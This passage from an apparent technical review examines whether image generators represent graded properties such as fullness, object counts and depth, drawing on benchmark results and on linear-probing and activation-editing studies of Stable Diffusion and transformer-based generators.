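A larger 2025 study tested fullness, again at the ends of the scale. Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram collected 200 prompts for common objects that are empty or lack something, such as a table without a bottle. A language model wrote half of the prompts and people wrote the rest. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each picture was correct. The table shows the share of correct pictures before and after they trained the generators further on pictures of empty objects.

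| Generator | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38 | 54 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 31 | 54 |
| SDXL | 33 | 56 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 19 | 56 |
| OmniGen | 20 | 44 |

The extra training pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself. GPT-4o-mini listed about 3,000 objects and wrote a simple prompt for each. Stable Diffusion generated several pictures per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini threw out those in which the object wasn't empty. GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the captions, so that "an empty table" might become "a table without any bottles on it". This left 7,600 pairs of pictures and captions.

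Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved by 16 points after training on a selection of its own output. It could already draw empty tables and shelves, but often failed to do so when asked because it didn't reliably connect the words to the picture. Training the same model on real photographs whose captions hinted at an empty state didn't help. It scored 35 or 36%, slightly below where it started. The rewritten captions helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 a good deal, since it reached only 42% without them, but they added just two points for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

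To test whether the models had learned something general about emptiness, the researchers tried 100 objects that were absent from the extra training, including a birdhouse, a guitar case and a billiard table. Stable Diffusion 1.5's score rose from 13% to 20%, so some of the improvement carried over to new objects, though the score remained low. The paper's introduction gives an average gain of 24.6 points on unseen objects, but that figure is for the main set of prompts. In some other pictures, the model overdid the emptiness so much that the object itself came out badly formed.

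The researchers also tested prompts for full objects, such as a tumbler full of water, although none of the extra training pictures showed a full object. GPT-4o-mini rated 40% of the pictures correct before the training and 39% after. A model with a single scale of fullness might be expected to improve at both ends when it learns to use one end better, so the lack of any gain is evidence for separate patterns for "empty" and "full". The evidence is slight, because the training did not target how the model responds to the word "full".

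It is also unclear how far the scores can be trusted. GPT-4o-mini both selected the training pictures and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce pictures that it scores highly. A second automatic scorer, VQAScore, also showed an improvement, averaging 17.2 points compared with GPT-4o-mini's 24.6. But before the training, GPT-4o-mini scored Stable Diffusion 1.5 about equally on empty objects (38%) and full ones (40%), while VQAScore gave it 42% and 68%. Only VQAScore's figures fit the researchers' idea that generators tend to produce full objects because photographs of them are more common.

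Models also struggle with other unusual states, and larger models aren't always better at them. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has difficulty drawing empty refrigerators. FLUX.1-dev tends to draw intact umbrellas when the prompt asks for broken ones, and it draws foals worse than smaller models do. The foal result could reflect a failure to represent age, or the model might have learned the word "foal" badly. Prompts for horses aged one month, one year and twenty years would be a better test of age because they all use the same noun.

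### The wine glass

The wine glass became the best-known example of this kind of failure in early 2025. In the forum thread *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, one user marked the empty part of the glass with ChatGPT's selection tool and asked for more wine there, but this didn't work. A reply predicted that GPT-4o's own image generation, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, might do much better than DALL-E.

OpenAI released 4o image generation on 25 March 2025 (*Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025). A later post in the same thread proposed closing the discussion because the problem had been with DALL-E and seemed to be gone. Success may still have depended on the wording. At about that time, the Hacker News user jjbinx007 complained that they still couldn't get a full glass, even after follow-up requests. Someone else got one by describing a glass "almost at the point of spilling over" and asking for the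 caption "HELL YEAH".

People explained the change in different ways. David Reid, a computer scientist writing for Liverpool Hope University a week after the release, argued that GPT-4o had gone from reproducing patterns to understanding fullness and the volume of liquids. A press piece reposted as *i asked chatgpt for full glass of wine* (2025) left open whether the new model was extrapolating or OpenAI had trained it on many pictures of brimming glasses. One Hacker News user thought the words "HELL YEAH" had suggested a party and so led the model to some training picture of a full glass, an explanation based on surface statistics.

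ChatGPT also improved on other unusual requests, which suggests that OpenAI did more than add pictures of wine glasses. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) repeated requests for things like a rabbit with four ears, giving ChatGPT three tries at each and describing the mistake after each failure. ChatGPT had failed on 11 of the requests in November 2024. In July 2025 it failed on only four of those 11, plus one new request, and most of its wrong pictures were closer to the target. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) judged GPT-4o better than Midjourney v6.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at giving objects the right colours, numbers and positions, though it struggled with uncommon geometric shapes.

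The improvement was therefore broad, so extra images of wine glasses can't fully explain it. But Reid's explanation doesn't follow from this. The new system differed from DALL-E 3 in several ways at once, and better captions or a stronger connection between text and image could improve results on many unusual requests without giving the model a general notion of fullness. The anecdotes also cover only one level, a glass filled to the brim. If the new model had simply learned a second pattern, it would draw half-full and brimming glasses well but have trouble at 70 percent.

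### Counting from one to ten

Researchers have tested prompts with enough different numbers of objects to see a scale. For *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Kajić, Wiles and colleagues generated 52,721 pictures with 12 models, and five people annotated each picture without seeing the prompt. The researchers start from what psychologists call the abstraction principle, that "two" stands for the same quantity in two apples and in two letters. Asking whether a model follows this principle is close to asking whether its representation of number is reusable.

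For simple prompts such as "7 kangaroos", DALL-E 3 drew the exact number in 94% of pictures when the prompt asked for one object, 76% for two, 67% for three and 44% for four. When the prompt asked for seven, 43% of pictures had more than ten objects, rising to 66% for eight, 76% for nine and 84% for ten. DALL-E 3 controlled the number precisely only at the low end of the scale, but its pictures still responded to larger requests, which a score based only on exact matches would not show.

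Kajić and colleagues also compared common nouns with rare ones. Nine of the 12 models drew the right number more often for common nouns, as one would expect if they had partly memorised pairings such as "three cats". DALL-E 3, SDXL and one version of Google's Imagen showed no significant difference. The researchers caution that they used only about 40 nouns. Rare objects may also be harder to draw, and objects that aren't recognisable can't be counted. Ten of the 12 models did better when the prompt spelled the number as a word instead of a digit, so part of the difficulty is in reading the prompt.

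The study also includes a short series of prompts with the amounts in words. They asked for no objects, a few or many, and people picked which of the three descriptions best fitted the picture, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Prompt | Lowest of the 12 models (%) | DALL-E 3 (%) | Highest of the 12 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 5 | 48 | 48 |
| "a few" | 33 | 52 | 68 |
| "many" | 48 | 98 | 98 |

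A generator that ignored the words "many", "a few" and "no" and always drew a lot of objects would score 100% on "many" and 0% on the other two. The real models did better than that on "a few", but most scored close to 0% on "no". Even DALL-E 3 consistently failed to draw a watermelon with no seeds or a cake with no candles. A prompt for zero objects, such as a table "without any bottles", has to name the object that should be absent, and the name alone may be enough to make the model draw it. Failure at zero is therefore weaker evidence against a scale than failure at three or four would be.

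The models did worst on partial quantities, which are closer to fullness. These prompts asked for, say, a cake cut into quarters, or a pencil with one half red and the other half blue. The 12 models' average scores ranged from 41% to 51%. The researchers put chance at 50%, because one of the two questions about a picture was often whether it contained the object at all. A picture of an apple passes that question however the apple is cut, so the scores are a poor measure of how well the models draw a half or a quarter. Scores did fall to between 16% and 48% on the harder prompts, where one piece had to be twice the size of another or half of an object had to be a different colour.

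Kajić and colleagues conclude that the models don't form abstract representations of numbers. Their results make it unlikely that a precise, general representation of number controls the pictures, at least in models from 2024 and earlier. But such a representation could still exist in the activations and get lost when the model has to place, say, nine separate objects in a picture.

### Saying a word twice

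An early attempt to increase an attribute gradually used repetition rather than numbers or degree words. Witteveen and Andrews (2022), in *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models*, added a descriptive word to a Stable Diffusion prompt once, twice, three times and five times, keeping the seed fixed. Users had reported that repeating a word strengthened its effect.

Repeating the word "minimalist" in a prompt worked to some extent. With more repetitions, details disappeared from the background, and with five, the subject began to change too. But Witteveen and Andrews found that repeating a word often had no effect, or an effect unrelated to its meaning. They also found that adding a single descriptive word usually changed a picture less than adding a noun or an artist's name.

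These results are weak evidence about whether Stable Diffusion had a scale for any of these properties. People rarely write "minimalist minimalist minimalist" in a caption, so the model had little chance to learn that the phrase means more minimalism. The failures may only show that repeating a word is a bad way to ask for more of a property. The successful case is a little more informative, because the pictures changed in the right direction even though the model had probably seldom seen such wording. But it involves only one word, and Witteveen and Andrews describe the change without measuring it.

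### Colours, materials and physical effects

Larger benchmarks, which test many abilities at once, give some idea of which attributes generators handle well. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, wrote 25 to 30 difficult prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure and had people mark every picture as right or wrong. These are some of the success rates for three of the five models, published in December 2025:

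| Kind of prompt | FLUX (%) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (%) | SDXL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| Shape | 60 | 50 | 3 |
| Texture | 43 | 63 | 23 |
| Scaling | 43 | 33 | 23 |
| Physics | 43 | 17 | 17 |
| Negation | 25 | 46 | 46 |

Colour is nearly solved for the newer models, but texture and size are much less reliable. The texture prompts were deliberately odd, such as a marble boat on a sea of sandpaper. A model that had learned textures only together with their usual objects would fail these prompts, so the lower scores fit that explanation. They don't prove it, because the prompts were also hard in other ways. The counting results, where every model scored zero in the main test, are difficult to interpret for the same reason. A typical prompt specified exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas on a plate, which is much harder than "7 kangaroos".

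One of the prompts tests a joint consequence, like the dent under the heavy ball. It asks for a person hitting a drum that has sand on it. A correct picture shows the sand flying up, although the prompt doesn't mention this. Of the five models, only Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew this correctly. VQAScore rated the wrong pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium above the correct one.

Hayes and colleagues also noticed that vision-language models are more likely to call a picture correct when they can read the original prompt. The failure rates in the study of empty objects may therefore be too low, because GPT-4o-mini read the caption before judging the pictures.

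Generators now handle simple attributes so well that GenEval, a popular 2023 benchmark covering objects, colours, small counts and positions, no longer tells the best ones apart. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people re-examine results on the older benchmark. People judged 96.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures correct when a language model had rewritten the prompts. The benchmark's automatic scoring gave 82.1%, because its checking software was too outdated to judge newer generators' pictures accurately.

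Their replacement combines up to three objects with colours, materials, patterns, relations and counts from two to seven. In December 2025 the best system, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the individual elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Each prompt contains three to ten elements, and if every element independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of the pictures would be entirely right. That is close to the measured 35.8%, so long prompts seem to fail mainly because they contain more elements to get wrong.

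Kamath and colleagues found that the leading models do well on attributes and badly on counting, positions and actions such as chasing. Many of the remaining attribute errors involved giving the right colour or material to the wrong object. All of these attributes are categories, however, so the test doesn't measure how models handle degrees. The prompts include a metal flamingo, but not one that is slightly or heavily rusted. A high score means that the model can connect the word "metal" with many different objects, including improbable ones, which is some evidence for a reusable pattern.

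### Newer systems

Results from 2026 suggest that image generators still have difficulty depicting physical consequences. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (May 2026), the best of 18 systems on physical logic scored 31.9 points, compared with 76.7 on the texture of materials. The other 17 scored between 11 and 24 on physical logic. Kramer and colleagues found a similar gap in DALL-E 2, whose pictures looked right but barely reflected the word "heavy". The two tests measure different things, so comparing them can't show how much has changed since 2023.

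*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined a different obstacle, using eight open models that can both write text and generate images. Some prompts described a series of changes to an object, such as a hat that somebody takes off, and the picture had to show the final state. A judge model rated between 3% and 12% of the pictures as correct when the models drew directly from these prompts, and between 11% and 26% when they reasoned in writing first.

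The researchers then gave the same model only the last part of that reasoning, a short description of the intended picture. This time, between 21% and 67% of the pictures were right. For one model, Bagel, the figure rose from 19% to 60%. In many cases, then, the model had already worked out the correct state in its text, but the picture didn't match it while the earlier states were still there. Yang and colleagues think that the text about those earlier states interferes with the image. A researcher who looked only at the pictures from the original prompts would have underestimated what the system had worked out.

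Newer models still have defaults. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes a search for biases in Gemini 3.1 Flash Image that found several statistically supported patterns in the colour of cats and in which hand people use when the prompt mentions neither. Such defaults don't interfere with a graded test if the prompt can override them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) suggests that prompts don't always override them. Its researchers needed pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs and road signs of the wrong shape, and had to reject many of the results. They consider this consistent with a bias towards familiar forms, but they rejected some of the pictures only because they were ambiguous or badly drawn.

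### Which attributes follow a scale

Number shows the strongest evidence of following a scale, although DALL-E 3 was exact only for the first few steps and drew too many objects after that. Lighting direction also changed largely in order in Chen, Wei and Yin's test of FLUX.1-dev, but other properties of the picture changed with it. The clearest case of a property stuck at a default is the fill level of a wine glass in generators before March 2025. Similarly, models tend to draw objects even when the prompt asks for zero of them.

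Studies of weight, stability, the emptiness of containers, broken umbrellas and young horses compare two levels or test only one end of the range. It is unknown whether the pictures would pass through the levels in between. Colour, material and pattern have been tested far more, but scored as either right or wrong. None of these studies tests rust or wetness as a graded attribute.

A graded series for fullness would not be hard to run. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) contains a prompt template that comes close to one. To make artificial training images for automated laboratories, its researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a photograph of a pipette tip and told it to set the liquid to a chosen percentage of the tip's length, leaving the camera angle, the background and the tip itself unchanged. Running the template at ten percentages and measuring the height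 of the liquid would give a graded test of fullness for one object. Repeating this with a bathtub and a wine glass would show whether the scale transfers.

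## Reading properties from the model's activations

With an open model, researchers can examine the images and also test whether the activations encode a property such as fullness, usually with a linear probe.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a denoiser's activations carry the fill level of a glass. The researcher generates a few hundred pictures of glasses and saves the activations of one layer at one denoising step, so that each picture comes with a list of, say, 1,280 numbers. Each picture also needs a label. The level measured in the finished picture is a better label than the level in the prompt, since the generator may have drawn something else. The researcher then sets some pictures aside for testing and fits the probe on the rest. For a property that comes in degrees, the probe is a linear regression:

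$$\hat{y}_i = w^{\top}h_i + b$$

A program chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the list of activations for picture $i$, $y_i$ is its measured fill level, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction, $w$ contains one weight per activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. For a yes-or-no property, the probe compares this weighted sum with a threshold.

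Finally, the researcher runs the probe on the set-aside pictures. This step is essential because 1,280 weights can fit 400 labels almost perfectly even if the labels are unrelated to the pictures. A test on tumblers alone shows only that the probe can read the level in tumblers.

### Why a good score is not enough

A good score shows that the information is available in a simple form at that layer, but the network may not use it. A denoiser receives the whole latent at every step, so its activations carry many facts about the picture, including some that no later layer needs.

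In *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example of why a better score on a test of a network's activations does not always mean a better network. They switched off part of the early layers in a diffusion model built from transformer layers. The network's error on its own prediction task rose from 0.385 to 0.418, but its activations, compared directly without fitting a probe, became better at matching corresponding parts of objects in different pictures. The deleted information had interfered with the matching test, although the network needed it later.

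Several controls help to interpret a probe's score. One is to shuffle the labels, so that each picture has the fill level of some other picture, and fit the probe again. Hewitt and Liang proposed such control tasks for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. For graded properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares errors instead:

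$$\text{error reduction} = 1-\frac{\text{error with real labels}}{\text{error with shuffled labels}}$$

If a probe misses the fill level by 6 points on average and its shuffled version misses by 24, the error reduction is 0.75. A value near zero means the probe has learned nothing about the property. But shuffling doesn't protect against correlated cues. If fuller glasses also tend to be darker, a probe that has learned to detect darkness will have a much lower error than the shuffled version.

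Another control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network with random weights. Even random layers preserve some information about their input, so the comparison shows how much of the probe's score depends on training.

A probe on the raw input (the latent or the pixels) tests whether the network's layers contribute anything, but this control can mislead too. Esmati and colleagues found that a linear probe could distinguish physically plausible videos from implausible ones using a video generator's activations, but not using its compressed input, and concluded that the generator had constructed the information. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) confirmed that linear probes on the input score only 50 to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. But a probe given the absolute size of the change between consecutive frames reached 77.9%, so the compressed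 input already contained much of the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't detect.

Lastly, the probe should be small, because a powerful probe can compute the property itself. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy when labelling parts of speech. By contrast, *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) recovers depth and camera position with a small transformer as the probe. A good result from such a probe shows that the activations are useful for estimating depth, but the probe may have done much of the computation.

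### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg applied linear probes to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They looked for two properties of a scene: which parts belong to the main object and which to the background, and how far each part is from the viewer.

They first generated 1,000 pictures, each from a different prompt and different noise. They discarded offensive and corrupted pictures, pictures without depth (such as black-and-white comic art) and those with no identifiable main object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 to fit the probes and the other 371 to test them. Because the true depth of an invented scene is unknown, they used two other networks to label the finished pictures. TRACER outlined the main object, and MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel.

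The probes took their input from the denoiser's 16 self-attention layers, where each region of the picture can use information from every other region. There was a separate probe for each layer at each of the 15 denoising steps, making 240 probes per property. Each probe used the same weights at every position in the grid, so it couldn't memorise that the main object is usually in the middle of a picture. The researchers then enlarged each probe's coarse map to the size of the picture and compared it with the label.

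For the foreground, they measured overlap with the Dice coefficient:

$$D = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where $A$ is the area that the probe marks as the main object and $B$ is the area in TRACER's outline. It is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that don't overlap. For depth, they used the root-mean-square error. MiDaS estimates only relative depth, without a unit, so the error is meaningful mainly in comparison with the baselines:

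| Source of the activations | Denoising step | Foreground overlap (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoiser, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Both properties are much easier to read from the trained denoiser's activations than from the untrained one's. The autoencoder does fairly well on the foreground once the noise is gone, but poorly on depth throughout. So the denoiser's activations contain depth in a linear form that Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg didn't find in the autoencoder, which handles the same latents.

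Both properties also become readable early. Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, when the picture still looks like noise to a person. In one example, the probe outlined the main object at step 2. In another, it recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5, whereas MiDaS couldn't recover it from the partly denoised picture until step 11. This comparison is a little unfair, because MiDaS was trained on ordinary pictures, while the denoiser's task is to remove noise. A probe fitted directly to the noisy latent would have been useful too.

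Four students at the University of California San Diego extended this work to shading. In Chen, Kulkarni and colleagues' *From Pixels to Pictures*, the probes' maps had a rank correlation with the labels of 0.71 for depth and 0.62 for shading. Both properties were readable from about step 3 of 15.

### Moving the foreground object

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg then tested whether the network uses the information the probes had found. They took the outline of the main object in each test picture and shifted it horizontally and vertically by 90 to 120 pixels, about a fifth of the picture's width. They then regenerated the picture from the same prompt and noise, but interrupted the denoiser during the first five steps. Each time, they kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations in the second half of the network until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, then let the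 denoiser continue.

The researchers made five shifted outlines for each of the 371 test pictures, or 1,855 in total. Before the intervention, the object's overlap with the shifted outline had a median Dice coefficient of 0.46, which would have stayed the same if the activations had no effect on layout. After the intervention, the median was 0.69. A perfect match was probably impossible, since even the probes agreed with TRACER only to 0.85. In one series, a motorbike moved across the picture as the researchers shifted its outline without changing the prompt.

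They also shifted whole depth maps, this time by adjusting every self-attention layer during the first three steps. The median error between the requested depth map and the edited picture's was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the unedited picture.

The foreground result is good evidence that the network uses this pattern to place the object. Random damage to the activations could have changed the picture but would rarely have moved the object to the place the researchers chose. The depth result is harder to interpret because shifting a depth map also shifts the outlines of everything in it, so a network that used only a map of outlines could produce much of the same improvement.

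A smaller experiment came closer to testing distance. The researchers copied an object's depth map to another place in the scene and increased the copy's depth in stages. A second object appeared there and seemed to move further away, becoming blurred in some pictures and smaller in one. But the researchers had shrunk the copy in the requested depth map to keep the perspective right, so the smaller size was part of the instruction. They edited these maps by hand for a few pictures and gave no overall score.

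### Depth or its visual cues?

Depth is hard to explain if generators learn only surface statistics. The same brown patch of pixels could belong to a nearby table or a distant wall. Stable Diffusion's training included no depth maps, and captions seldom include distances. If the network had stored only local patches and word-image pairings, it would be unclear why one set of weights can recover distance in hotel rooms, streets and portraits. The denoiser's convolutional layers, which combine information from small neighbourhoods, also gave weaker results than its self-attention layers, as one would expect if depth depends on the whole scene.

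One objection is that distance correlates with many simpler features. Backgrounds are often blurred, the ground near the bottom of a picture is usually close, and textures look finer further away. A linear probe adds up activations, so it could combine a blur detector, a texture detector and position information into a good estimate of depth, even if the network never combined them. Comparison with the untrained network doesn't rule this out, because that network would lack those detectors too.

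The labels make the problem worse because they come from MiDaS, a neural network that also estimates depth from the picture alone, presumably from similar cues. If MiDaS labeled every blurred region as distant, a probe that tracked blur would match its labels and score highly. Even the blurring of the second object is ambiguous, since we would expect the same result if the probe had found blur rather than depth.

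Better labels would answer part of this objection. Answering the rest requires scenes in which the cues are misleading or absent. If a quantity read from the activations stayed accurate when blur, position and texture were each misleading, it would be hard to explain by any one of those cues.

### Seven properties in real photographs

The study with better labels is Zhan, Zheng and colleagues' *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2024). It used real photographs with existing annotations, including recorded depth, and asked yes-or-no questions about two regions of the same photograph:

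- **Same plane:** do both regions lie on one flat surface?
- **Perpendicular planes:** do they lie on surfaces at right angles?
- **Material:** do they consist of the same material?
- **Support:** does the second region hold up the first, as a table holds up paper?
- **Shadow:** is one region the shadow of the other?
- **Occlusion:** are they parts of one object that something in front has split in two?
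- **Depth:** is the first region further away?

The researchers compressed each photograph into a latent, added noise and passed the result through Stable Diffusion's denoiser with an empty prompt, so the prompt could not reveal the answer. They averaged the activations over each region and gave a linear classifier the difference between the two averages. For symmetric questions, such as whether two materials match, they used the absolute difference.

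For every property, they fitted classifiers on 400 photographs, used another 100 to choose the best layer and noise level, and tested the chosen classifier on up to 1,000 new photographs. Each score below is the area under the ROC curve, as a percentage. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50.

| Property | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | DINOv1 | VQGAN |
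|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 81.3 |
| Perpendicular planes | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 62.0 |
| Material | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 65.5 |
| Support | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 84.1 |
| Shadow | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 89.0 |
| Occlusion | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 78.4 |
| Depth | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 91.8 |

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, the two DINO networks were trained on images without captions, and VQGAN is an older autoregressive image generator. Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 had the best scores on every property, although some leads are only a few tenths of a point and the paper gives no error bars.

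Zhan and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's activations predict geometry, support, shadows and depth well, and material and occlusion less well. However, the score for perpendicular planes, a geometry question, is 86.0, which is much closer to the score for occlusion (84.8) than to that for the other geometry question (96.3). They also note that a linear probe may have missed information about material and occlusion.

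These results largely remove the worry about labels, but not the one about cues. The depth question used only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and four of the five networks scored above 97. In photographs of rooms, the farther region is probably often the higher one, so a classifier might do well using position alone. An object's own shadow usually touches it, which could make the shadow question easier too. The study compares the networks with random guessing. A comparison with a classifier given only each region's position, size and average colour would have shown how much these cues explain.

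### Transformer-based generators

Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, probed eight networks for the direction from which a camera views a scene. Three of them are newer image generators, diffusion models built from transformer layers: PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3 and DiT. The computer-rendered scenes contain a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor. As the camera moves around the spheres, its lens and aim change to keep their centres at the same two pixels, so a probe can't use their positions in the image to infer the viewing direction.

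Ding fitted linear probes on some scenes and camera positions, tested them on other scenes, and compared them with a small neural network that received only image measurements, such as sphere sizes and shadow shapes. When the test cameras were near the training cameras, the small network's estimate of the direction was off by 2.4 degrees on average, and the PixArt-α probe's by 4.5. An ordinary probing study, without this comparison, would have counted the 4.5-degree error as a success.

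The probes outperformed the rival at camera positions well outside the training range. There the rival's error rose to 63 degrees, while the probes' errors were 6.5 degrees for PixArt-α, 8.3 for DiT, 7.7 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 22.3 for Stable Diffusion 3. Random guessing would give an error of 90 degrees. PixArt-α's activations therefore hold the direction in a form that works further outside the training range than the measured cues do, at least for spheres. When cylinders replaced the spheres, the probe's error outside the range rose to 68 degrees. With scanned household objects, the errors for PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 exceeded 90 degrees, although the error for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was only 14.

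Ding also edited the pattern in PixArt-α while the model regenerated a scene. Edits meant to turn the view by 90 or 180 degrees never moved it by more than 7. They instead changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the floor. Deleting the pattern from one layer did make the direction harder to read in later layers, so information about direction passes through the pattern. But the pattern is only in the activations for the spheres, and the floor and background probably affect the viewpoint more. Direction can therefore be read from the pattern, but as far as these edits can show, the model makes little use of it to set the viewpoint.

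Probing results depend on the layer in these generators as well. Meng and colleagues found that information about a picture's content peaks somewhere in the middle of the network and declines as later layers prepare the output. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) cites similar results for physical and spatial properties in video generators. In *Seg4Diff* (2025), layer 9 was among the best for separating objects in Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, as were layers 12 and 17 in FLUX.1-dev. A researcher who probed only the last layer could easily miss a representation of fullness.

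### Combining a probe with graded prompts

A graded-prompt test compares the fill level requested in the prompt with the level in the picture. A probe adds a third measurement, the level it predicts from the model's activations. The researcher trains the probe on tumblers, mugs and jars at 0, 25, 75 and 100 percent full, then fixes its weights and tests it on a wine glass at those four levels and at 50 percent. Neither the wine glass nor the 50 percent level appears in the training data.

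Here are three possible results, using invented numbers and the wine glass from the earlier worked example:

| Requested fill (%) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level in the picture (%) | 4 | 25 | 38 | 41 | 43 |
| Probe, result A (%) | 5 | 26 | 47 | 70 | 92 |
| Probe, result B (%) | 6 | 24 | 39 | 42 | 44 |
| Probe, result C (%) | 31 | 28 | 33 | 30 | 32 |

In result A, the activations carry the requested level in the same form as for the other containers, but the picture doesn't show that level. This would mean the network has a general pattern for fullness that something later overrides. In result B, the probe tracks the level the model draws, which suggests that the wine glass shares the pattern but the limit at about 43 percent is already in place at this layer. In result C, what the probe found in tumblers, mugs and jars doesn't extend to wine glasses.

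Result A could also occur if the probe has only learned to detect words like "full". To check this, the researcher can subtract each prompt's average from both the labels and the activations before fitting, which leaves only the differences between seeds. For example, one "half full" tumbler might be 44 percent full and another 57 percent. A probe that predicts this difference can't be relying on the words, because both images have the same prompt.

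No published study appears to have fitted a probe on some objects and levels of a graded prompt series and tested it on others. Ding used a graded property and tested positions outside the training range, but kept the prompt fixed. In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the activations of a video generator, DynamiCrafter, to predict how bouncy a ball is, how thick a liquid is and how much friction a surface has. They trained on simulated videos and also tested on real ones, a demanding form of transfer. But their probe was not linear, they trained an input to the generator along with the probe, and direct measurements of the motion predicted the properties better than the activations did.

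The closest study to a graded-prompt test that also examines the model's activations is *DifFRACT* (2026), which used prompts for one, three and five red apples. In the part of the network that processes the image, the researchers found a feature (a recurring pattern in the activations) that grows stronger as the number of objects increases. The part that processes the text was less orderly. For one apple, the active features stood for "one" and "single". For three, the main feature was "three", with some activity for "two" and "several". For five, features for every number from two to eight were active. This fits the finding by Kajić and colleagues that generators become less exact as the requested number rises. It suggests that the image side has a rough scale for quantity and that the text side doesn't specify an exact point on it, but red apples alone can't show whether the same scale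 applies to other objects.

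## Where and when the property is decided

The test with red apples suggests that a generator's text side and image side can carry the same property in different forms. For fullness, the text encoder might already represent "half full" as a general degree, and the denoiser might only draw it. In that case, a researcher looking for a representation of fullness in the denoiser would be looking in the wrong network. Or the text encoder might pass on little more than the words, and the denoiser might compute what they imply for a glass, a bathtub or a bookshelf.

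### The case for the text encoder

Braunstein and colleagues argue that the property is decided in the text encoder. They used an existing dataset in which people had rated 1,000 nouns from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, such as "is it heavy?". They gave Stable Diffusion each noun alone as a prompt and generated 50 images of it, each from different noise. They recorded the output of every CLIP layer and, at every denoising step, the denoiser's output and its bottleneck, the middle of the network, where the grid is smallest.

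The researchers compressed each recording to its main directions of variation and fitted a separate linear probe for every attribute. They trained each probe on 800 nouns and used it to predict the ratings of the other 200, rotating the groups until every noun had been in the test set. They then compared each probe with chance using a permutation test, in which they shuffled the people's ratings 2,500 times and counted how often the shuffled ratings fitted the predictions better than the real ones did.

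Nearly all the probes beat chance, including 99.74% of those on the final latent. But their average error was lowest at CLIP's last layer, and significantly higher at the denoiser's bottleneck and output at every step. The error rose at the output during the early steps and then levelled off, while it stayed nearly constant at the bottleneck. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP supplies the object's meaning and that the denoiser acts as a visual decoder.

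Attributes typical of living things, such as having paws or being able to run, had lower prediction errors than average throughout. Perceptual attributes such as curviness had higher errors. Size attributes were predicted better than average in the bottleneck and worse in the output. The researchers were surprised that, in a model built to make pictures, "spatial" attributes, which concern an object's appearance or physical make-up, had higher errors than non-spatial ones such as "do you love it?"

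This last comparison is hard to interpret because the error is in rating points, and some attributes hardly vary. Almost none of the 1,000 nouns names an insect, so a probe that always predicted 1 would have a small error on "is it an insect?" without any information about insects. The same applies to paws and beaks. Part of the advantage of living things could come from how few of the nouns name them.

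The ratings for "Is it dense?" were spread fairly evenly, yet its probe on CLIP's output failed the permutation test in at least one of the five groups. Braunstein and colleagues suggest that density is difficult because it is the ratio of weight to size, and that captions seldom mention it. The probe for "Is it heavy?" passed in every group. The researchers also suggest that CLIP may estimate weight largely from size, which would work for bears and feathers but not for density.

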